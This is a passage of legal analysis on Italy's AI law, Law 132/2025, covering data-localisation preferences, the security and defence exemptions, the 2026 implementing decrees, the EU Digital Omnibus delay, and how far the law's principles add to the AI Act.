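If the system answers residents' questions about bus timetables and refuse collection, the buyer would struggle to defend this result. The data are not strategic, so Article 5(1)(d) does not support the bonus, and there is no threat to public security. The Frankfurt bidder could ask an administrative court to annul the award and would have a good chance of success.

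The buyer has a much better case if the system analyses weaknesses in the controls of the national electricity grid. A leak could help a hostile state cut off power, so the data would fit ACN's strategic category. But the buyer must still explain why storing the data in Frankfurt is riskier than storing it in Milan. It might show that Italian security staff must be able to reach and isolate the servers within an hour, or that the system must keep working if connections abroad fail.

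Fear of access by a foreign government is a weaker reason to favour data centres in Italy. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever it stores them. An American-owned data centre in Milan may therefore be more exposed than a German-owned one in Frankfurt. Encryption with keys only the buyer holds would address this risk more directly and leave the competition open to both bidders.

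Awarding points for storage in Italy also weakens the security argument. The Frankfurt bidder would have won with a slightly higher quality score, despite its location. If storage abroad were a serious threat, one would expect the buyer to make storage in Italy a condition of bidding. Article 15 of the procurement directive allows a state to depart from the ordinary rules for the most sensitive contracts, but only where less intrusive measures cannot protect its essential security interests.

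Italy has used a less restrictive model elsewhere. Under its cybersecurity law, Law 90/2024, cybersecurity technology from Italy and from other EU and NATO countries can earn bonus points in certain security-related tenders. A similar rule in Article 5(1)(d) would have treated data centres in Milan and Frankfurt equally.

### The deleted duty to use servers in Italy

An earlier version of the bill contained a much stricter rule. Senato della Repubblica's two-column print shows that Article 6(2), as the Senate passed it in March 2025, required all AI systems "intended for use in the public sphere" to run on servers in Italy, except those used abroad in military operations. The Chamber deleted the paragraph in June. *Italy plans to set up AI coordination committee* (Bertuzzi, 2025) called the rule a "controversial data localization requirement".

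The duty's stated purpose, in the same paragraph, was to guarantee the sovereignty and security of citizens' sensitive data. This makes some sense, because Italian authorities can inspect or seize a server in Italy without asking another state for help. But the duty applied whether or not a system held sensitive data.

Anitec-Assinform objected mainly to that breadth. It argued that "public sphere" could include private companies that supply water, energy or transport, and even cameras in public places. It warned that public bodies would lose access to most AI systems, including some already in use. The association also thought the duty conflicted with EU free movement rules, the no-new-obligations clause and the milder preference in Article 5(1)(d). It proposed limiting the duty to the security and defence activities listed in Article 6(1).

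One of its members, the telecoms company TIM, dissented without giving reasons. TIM was then the largest shareholder in Polo Strategico Nazionale, a company that runs data centres in Italy for public bodies, so the duty could have brought it business.

The opposition Democratic Party objected for a different reason. According to Deputati PD, a general duty to use Italian servers did not guarantee transparency or security. The party claimed credit for the deletion, together with the other opposition parties, but the governing coalition had a majority in the Chamber and must have accepted it. The Democrats had wanted stronger data protection in place of the duty and complained that the government offered none. They did secure an amendment directing ACN to prioritise Italian and European partners in developing AI, which again did not distinguish between Italy and the rest of the EU.

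The deletion probably spared Italy a dispute with the Commission. The duty was clearly a localisation requirement, and it covered far more than public security. The Senate had also added it after Italy notified the original bill, so Italy would probably have had to notify it separately. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a state cannot enforce an unnotified technical rule against companies.

### Whom Article 6 exempts

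What remains of Article 6 concerns security and defence. The text in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, Italy's official journal, exempts four groups of activities from the law:

- the work of the intelligence services for national security, meaning the domestic agency AISI, the foreign agency AISE and the department that coordinates them;
- ACN's cybersecurity and resilience work to protect national security in cyberspace;
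- the work of the armed forces for national defence;
- police work, for national security, against the crimes listed in two provisions of Law 146/2006, which cover terrorism, subversion and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The exempt bodies must still respect the rights and freedoms in the Constitution, as well as Article 3(4), which protects democratic life and debate. For example, an intelligence service could not rely on Article 6 to justify using AI-written posts to influence an Italian election. Article 6(2) also keeps the requirements of Article 3(2) on the quality of data and development processes. Separate rules in the Privacy Code and ACN's founding decree govern the personal data that the intelligence services and ACN process with AI.

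The other principles in Article 3, including human oversight, explainability and cybersecurity, do not apply to the excluded activities. The Constitution still provides some of the same protections, such as the prohibition of discrimination. But Law 132/2025 does not require an intelligence service to let a person review its software's output before acting on it.

### How the exemption compares with the AI Act

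AssoSoftware described the bill's exemption for defence as similar to the one in the AI Act. The two exemptions have a similar aim but apply different tests. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national-security purposes, whatever body uses them. Article 6(1) of the Italian law lists particular bodies and activities, and does not require a system to be used only for those activities.

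The difference matters for private contractors. A company that builds a targeting system solely for the Italian army is outside the AI Act, but Article 6(1) of Law 132/2025 does not list private companies. Article 6(3) partly addresses this for national security by providing for special rules on private and public bodies that work exclusively for that purpose, but it does not mention defence contractors as such.

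Purpose matters still more for systems with several uses. Suppose the Italian police buy software that compares faces in recorded camera footage with a database of photographs, and use it both to trace a terrorist cell and to identify burglars. Under Article 6(1), the Italian law does not cover the terrorism investigation if its purpose is national security, but it does cover the burglary investigation.

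The software's purpose is not exclusively security-related under the AI Act. Under Recital 24, a system sold for both national security and law enforcement falls within the Act, although its use for national security remains exempt. The provider must meet the high-risk requirements for biometric identification once they apply, even if the police bought the software mainly to fight terrorism. The police must also follow the Act's rules for deployers when they use the software to search for burglars.

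Italy also cannot place all counter-terrorism work outside the AI Act by calling it national security. Article 5(1)(h) sets conditions for police use of real-time face recognition in public to prevent a terrorist attack, so at least some of this work counts as ordinary law enforcement under the Act. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about telephone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. The 2026 decrees contain further Italian rules on police use of AI.

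ACN faces a similar problem with less at stake. It might use the same program to detect a foreign state's attack on a ministry and to help a small company recover from ordinary ransomware. The second use would bring the program under the AI Act, but the program would probably not be high-risk, so few duties would apply. ACN also supervises compliance with the AI Act in Italy, so it could have to judge whether its own program is exempt.

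The AI Act imposes no obligations on systems used only for security or defence, but Article 6(2) of the Italian law requires them to have sound data and development processes. Anitec-Assinform reads the no-new-obligations clause as protecting activities that the AI Act excludes, such as scientific research, from extra Italian duties. If the same reasoning applied to security systems, it would cancel the data-quality requirement and leave the first sentence of Article 6(2) with almost no purpose. A court would more likely treat the requirement as a specific exception to the clause, particularly since it binds the state's own services.

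Article 6(3) leaves the practical details to two regulations, one for the intelligence services and the bodies that work with them and one for ACN, and sets no deadline for either. It is unclear whether the government has adopted them. The public may never see the intelligence services regulation in full, because Article 43 of Law 124/2007 allows decrees on those services to set their own rules on publication.

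## The 2026 decrees and the dispute over what the principles add

In autumn 2026 the Italian government adopted two legislative decrees under Law 132/2025. Such decrees have the force of law, within limits that Parliament sets in advance. Decree 160/2026 covers police use of AI and liability for harm, and Decree 179/2026 covers supervision and penalties. The two decrees give some of the principles practical effect, but mainly for systems that the AI Act already treats as high-risk.

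### Police use, crimes and damages

Legislative Decree 160/2026 came into force on 30 September 2026. According to the legal news service NT+ Diritto (*Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026), the police may now use biometric data to identify people in real time in specified cases, if a judicial authority approves. The AI Act lets each member state decide whether to allow this in public places for certain serious purposes, such as finding kidnap victims.

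The decree also bans biometric databases built by mass, untargeted collection from the web. This adds little, because Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act already bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases in that way.

A new Article 437-bis of the Criminal Code punishes people who fail to adopt the security or human oversight measures prescribed for high-risk systems, if the failure endangers life or safety. The penalty is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the danger is to State security. Tampering with a high-risk system carries two to six years, or three to ten if State security is at risk. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, an article on a legal website, reports that the decree also adds AI offences to the list of crimes for which Italian law can hold companies liable.

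Article 3(3) of Law 132/2025 calls for human oversight of AI but sets no penalty, so the new offence makes that principle partly enforceable. But because the offence covers only high-risk systems and dangerous omissions, it does more to enforce Article 14 of the AI Act than to enforce the broader Italian principle.

The decree also helps people who claim damages for harm caused by AI. NT+ Diritto lists four measures:

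- access to the system's technical documentation
- a presumption that the violation caused the harm
- the option of suing in a court near the claimant's home
- a direct claim against the insurer

These measures fill a gap in the AI Act, which has no rules on compensation. They are less new to EU law as a whole, because the 2024 Product Liability Directive gives people harmed by defective products, including software, similar help with evidence and proof.

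### Supervision and the reference to the principles

Legislative Decree 179/2026 came into force on 23 October 2026. It divides supervision among several authorities, as Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* explains. AgID oversees the bodies that certify high-risk systems, while ACN supervises the market and acts as Italy's contact point for the EU. The Bank of Italy and the regulators for financial markets and insurance supervise high-risk systems in their own sectors.

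The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, supervises the sensitive uses listed in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. These include systems intended to influence elections, so an independent body will oversee the AI systems most relevant to the democratic principle in Article 3(4) of Law 132/2025.

Article 3 of the decree recalls the fundamental principles of Law 132/2025. Orlando and Zampone (2026), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, describe the first chapter of the June draft as containing only definitions, so the government probably added this reference late. A court could use the reference to interpret unclear rules in the decree. For example, if an inspection power could be read in two ways, the court could prefer the reading that made human oversight easier to check.

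New rules on employment may go further. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull'uso illegittimo dell'AI* (2026) reports that sanctions against workers are void if they are based on unlawful use of AI. Employers must tell staff about systems that affect decisions, and employees can ask how much AI influenced a decision. These rules probably come from Decree 179/2026, whose draft included a part on employment law. They turn the principle of transparency into a right that workers can use against employers.

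### Whether breaching a principle has consequences

Articles 1 to 6 of Law 132/2025 set no penalties. Under Italian law, an authority can impose a fine only if legislation provides for it, so ACN could not fine a company simply for breaching Article 3(3) unless Decree 179/2026 attached a penalty to the principles. That is unlikely, because Article 24 of Law 132/2025 required the government to give the authorities the enforcement powers provided for in the AI Act and did not require penalties for breaching the Italian principles.

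The presumption of causation probably does not cover them either. Someone claiming damages must normally prove that the defendant's wrongful act caused the harm, but the decree reverses part of that burden. Article 24(5) of Law 132/2025 instructed the government to take account of the AI Act's risk categories and obligations when setting rules on proof. This suggests that the claimant must show a breach of an AI Act obligation to rely on the presumption. If the decree extended the presumption to every Italian principle, a defendant could argue that the government had exceeded its powers under Article 76 of the Constitution.

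The principles could still matter indirectly. Italian law treats failure to observe laws as a form of negligence, so a claimant might cite Article 3(3) to show that a company was at fault. The company would answer that it had no duty to breach, because Article 3(5) rules out new obligations. Similarly, a worker could argue under the employment rules that using AI without human oversight is "unlawful" and makes a sanction void.

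Italian courts do not appear to have settled any of these points. As of early December 2026, no widely reported ruling had depended on Articles 1 to 6. This is unsurprising, since the articles had been in force for only 14 months and contained no penalties for companies to challenge.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The EU has meanwhile postponed the part of the AI Act that overlaps most with the Italian principles. It did so in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is dated 8 July 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

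| AI Act rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, with extra time until 2 December 2026 for existing generative systems to mark their output |
| New bans on AI for sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
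| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Recital 40 of the Omnibus gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities. The Commission had wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but Orlando and Zampone report that the final regulation sets fixed dates instead.

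The Italian principles have applied since 10 October 2025, and the Omnibus did not suspend them. Under the original timetable, the AI Act's oversight rules for listed high-risk uses would have followed Article 3(3) of the Italian law by less than ten months. The gap is now almost 26 months. During that time, Article 3(3) appears to require human oversight of software that ranks job applicants, for example, while Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet require it.

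The gap could last much longer for some products. Under Recital 39 of the EU regulation, a company that lawfully sells the first unit of a high-risk system before the new date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Article 14 for years.

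Courts would probably not accept the Italian principles as a substitute for the AI Act's delayed obligations until those obligations apply, because the conforming-interpretation clause refers to the AI Act as amended. A supporter could argue that Article 3(5) rules out only obligations that the AI Act does not contain, and that the Act already contains a duty of human oversight, even though it does not yet apply. But a duty that starts two years early is new for the company that has to comply with it, and imposing it would undo the delay in Italy.

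The delay also complicates the new crime in Article 437-bis. It has applied since September 2026 to people who omit measures prescribed for high-risk systems, but the main EU rules prescribing those measures only start to apply in December 2027. Unless the decree's transitional provisions resolve this, prosecutors will have to rely on measures prescribed by other laws. The Italian principles are too vague to supply them, because the Constitution requires criminal laws to define in advance what they punish.

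### What EU law allows a state to repeat

The dispute over the principles depends partly on how far a member state may restate an EU regulation. In Case 39/72, *Commission v Italy* (1973), the Court of Justice ruled against Italy for copying European rules on payments to farmers who slaughtered dairy cows or kept milk off the market. The Court held that states could not use methods that endangered a regulation's "simultaneous and uniform application" across the Community.

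The Court has since allowed some repetition. In Case 272/83, another *Commission v Italy* (1985), Italian regional laws included parts of EU rules on farmers' associations. The Court accepted that a regional law could repeat certain elements of a regulation to make the combined European, national and regional rules coherent and understandable.

Case C-541/16, *Commission v Denmark* (2018), concerned foreign lorries making deliveries within Denmark. An EU regulation limited the number of these trips but did not specify how many loading and unloading points each trip could include, so Denmark set its own limit. The Court restated its limits on national measures but ruled in Denmark's favour because the regulation had left room for such a rule.

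The case law therefore supports the critics where Italy restates rules on a subject that the AI Act already covers fully, and the law's defenders where Italy fills a gap or openly repeats a rule to make the whole easier to understand.

### Do the principles complement the AI Act or repeat it?

Cleary Gottlieb's memorandum *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025) presents the Italian law as a complement to the AI Act, standing "alongside" it. Burelli and Anrò are much more sceptical. They regard many of the principles as repetition and the clauses linking them to the AI Act as superfluous.

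One argument for the principles is that they guide the government's decrees. Decree 179/2026 refers to the principles, and the Constitutional Court interprets a delegation of power in light of the whole law that contains it. If a future decree allowed public bodies to use AI without any human oversight, a challenger could cite Article 3(3) as evidence that the government had exceeded its delegated power.

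The critics can reply that Article 24 gives the government separate, more detailed instructions. The most concrete rules in the decrees also draw more on the AI Act than on the principles. The new crime concerns high-risk systems, which are an EU category, and the police rules use an option in Article 5 of the AI Act. The government could have written both without Articles 1 to 6. So far, the critics have the stronger argument, although a constitutional challenge could change that.

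Supporters also point out that the principles reach systems outside the high-risk category. But the AI Act already addresses those systems. Under Article 95, the EU and member states encourage companies to apply high-risk standards to them voluntarily. According to Recital 1, the Act also prevents states from restricting the development, sale and use of AI unless it explicitly authorises them to do so. Similarly, the Omnibus's new Article 4a lets companies process sensitive personal data to find bias in lower-risk systems, under strict conditions, but does not oblige them to look for it.

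The critics therefore have a strong objection to any Italian principle that would make such standards compulsory. Such a principle may conflict with the AI Act if it adds a duty, and may have little effect if it does not.

The objection does not defeat every principle. Article 2(11) of the AI Act expressly lets states protect workers more strongly when employers use AI. The Italian rules on journalism, regional powers and parental consent also do more than repeat the Act. The greater obstacle here is Article 3(5) of Italy's own law. Read literally, it cancels extra duties for AI systems even where EU law would allow them.

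The two sides also disagree about the references to the Constitution in Article 3. Supporters value them, while critics reply that an ordinary law cannot strengthen a Constitution that already applies to AI. This is true, but the references may make constitutional values easier to use in disputes between private parties, because a judge deciding whether a company used AI fairly now has a statute that connects those values to AI.

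Article 1(2) requires the law to be interpreted in line with the AI Act. The critics are right that this is redundant, because Italian courts must already interpret national law consistently with EU law as far as possible. But the clause also cites the AI Act by number, which makes it hard to accuse the law of concealing its European origin.

Article 3(5) is harder to call superfluous, because the primacy of EU law removes only Italian duties that conflict with EU law, while Article 3(5) seems also to remove duties that go beyond the AI Act without conflicting with it. The clause protects companies, but it also weakens the claim that the principles complement the AI Act.

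### A low-risk tool without human oversight

Suppose an online lighting shop uses AI software to sort customers' emails and close complaints that it classifies as repetitive. Nobody checks its decisions. Two customers write that a lamp overheats, but the software closes both complaints and the shop keeps selling the lamp. A third customer's lamp then starts a fire that causes €10,000 of damage.

The software is not high-risk, so Article 14 of the AI Act does not require its developer to build in human oversight. The shop does not have to appoint people to oversee it either, because Article 26 imposes that duty only on deployers of high-risk systems. Article 3(3) of the Italian law calls for human oversight without limiting it to high-risk systems, but Article 3(5) provides that the law creates no new obligations. There are three main ways to reconcile these two provisions.

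| Reading of Article 3(3) | Did the shop breach it? | Effect on the customer's claim |
|---|---|---|
| A binding duty | Yes | The breach helps to prove fault |
| No effect beyond the AI Act | No | The customer must rely on ordinary negligence law |
| A guide to applying existing duties | There is no separate duty to breach | The lack of oversight supports the argument that the shop was careless |

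The first reading follows the wording of Article 3(3), under which AI "must" be developed and applied with human oversight. The shop would not need an employee to read every email. Article 3(1) also requires proportionality, so a daily check of closed complaints that mention heat, smoke or injury might be enough. But this reading leaves Article 3(5) almost no purpose and makes oversight compulsory where the AI Act leaves it voluntary.

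The second reading gives full effect to Article 3(5). Law 132/2025 would not require the shop to have any human oversight of the software, and Burelli and Anrò would be right that Article 3(3) repeats the AI Act. But this reading leaves Article 3(3) with no effect for most AI systems, even though Parliament put both paragraphs in the same article and courts usually try to give each provision some effect.

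The third reading is the most convincing. Article 2043 of the Civil Code already makes people liable for harm they cause through negligence, so the shop's duty of care does not come from the AI law. A judge could still use Article 3(3) to help decide what a careful shop would have done. This gives both Article 3(3) and Article 3(5) a purpose and creates no separate obligation for the AI system. But the judge would have to consider the facts of each case, because treating every lack of human oversight as negligence would create the general duty that Article 3(5) excludes.

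The readings differ little in practice. The shop would probably face no fine under any of them, and Article 437-bis would not apply because the software is not high-risk. The customer would probably also have to prove, without the new presumption, that closing the complaints led to the fire. Two ignored warnings are strong evidence of carelessness even without Article 3(3), so the principle would matter more in a closer case, such as one where the shop had received a single, vague complaint.

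The answer would change if the shop used AI to assign shifts based on employees' past behaviour. That use is high-risk, so the AI Act will require human oversight from December 2027, unless the system qualifies for the exception for older models. Until then, the same three readings are possible. The first would be easier to reconcile with EU law than in the email example, because Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows stronger protection for workers. Article 3(5) of the Italian law would still be an obstacle to it.
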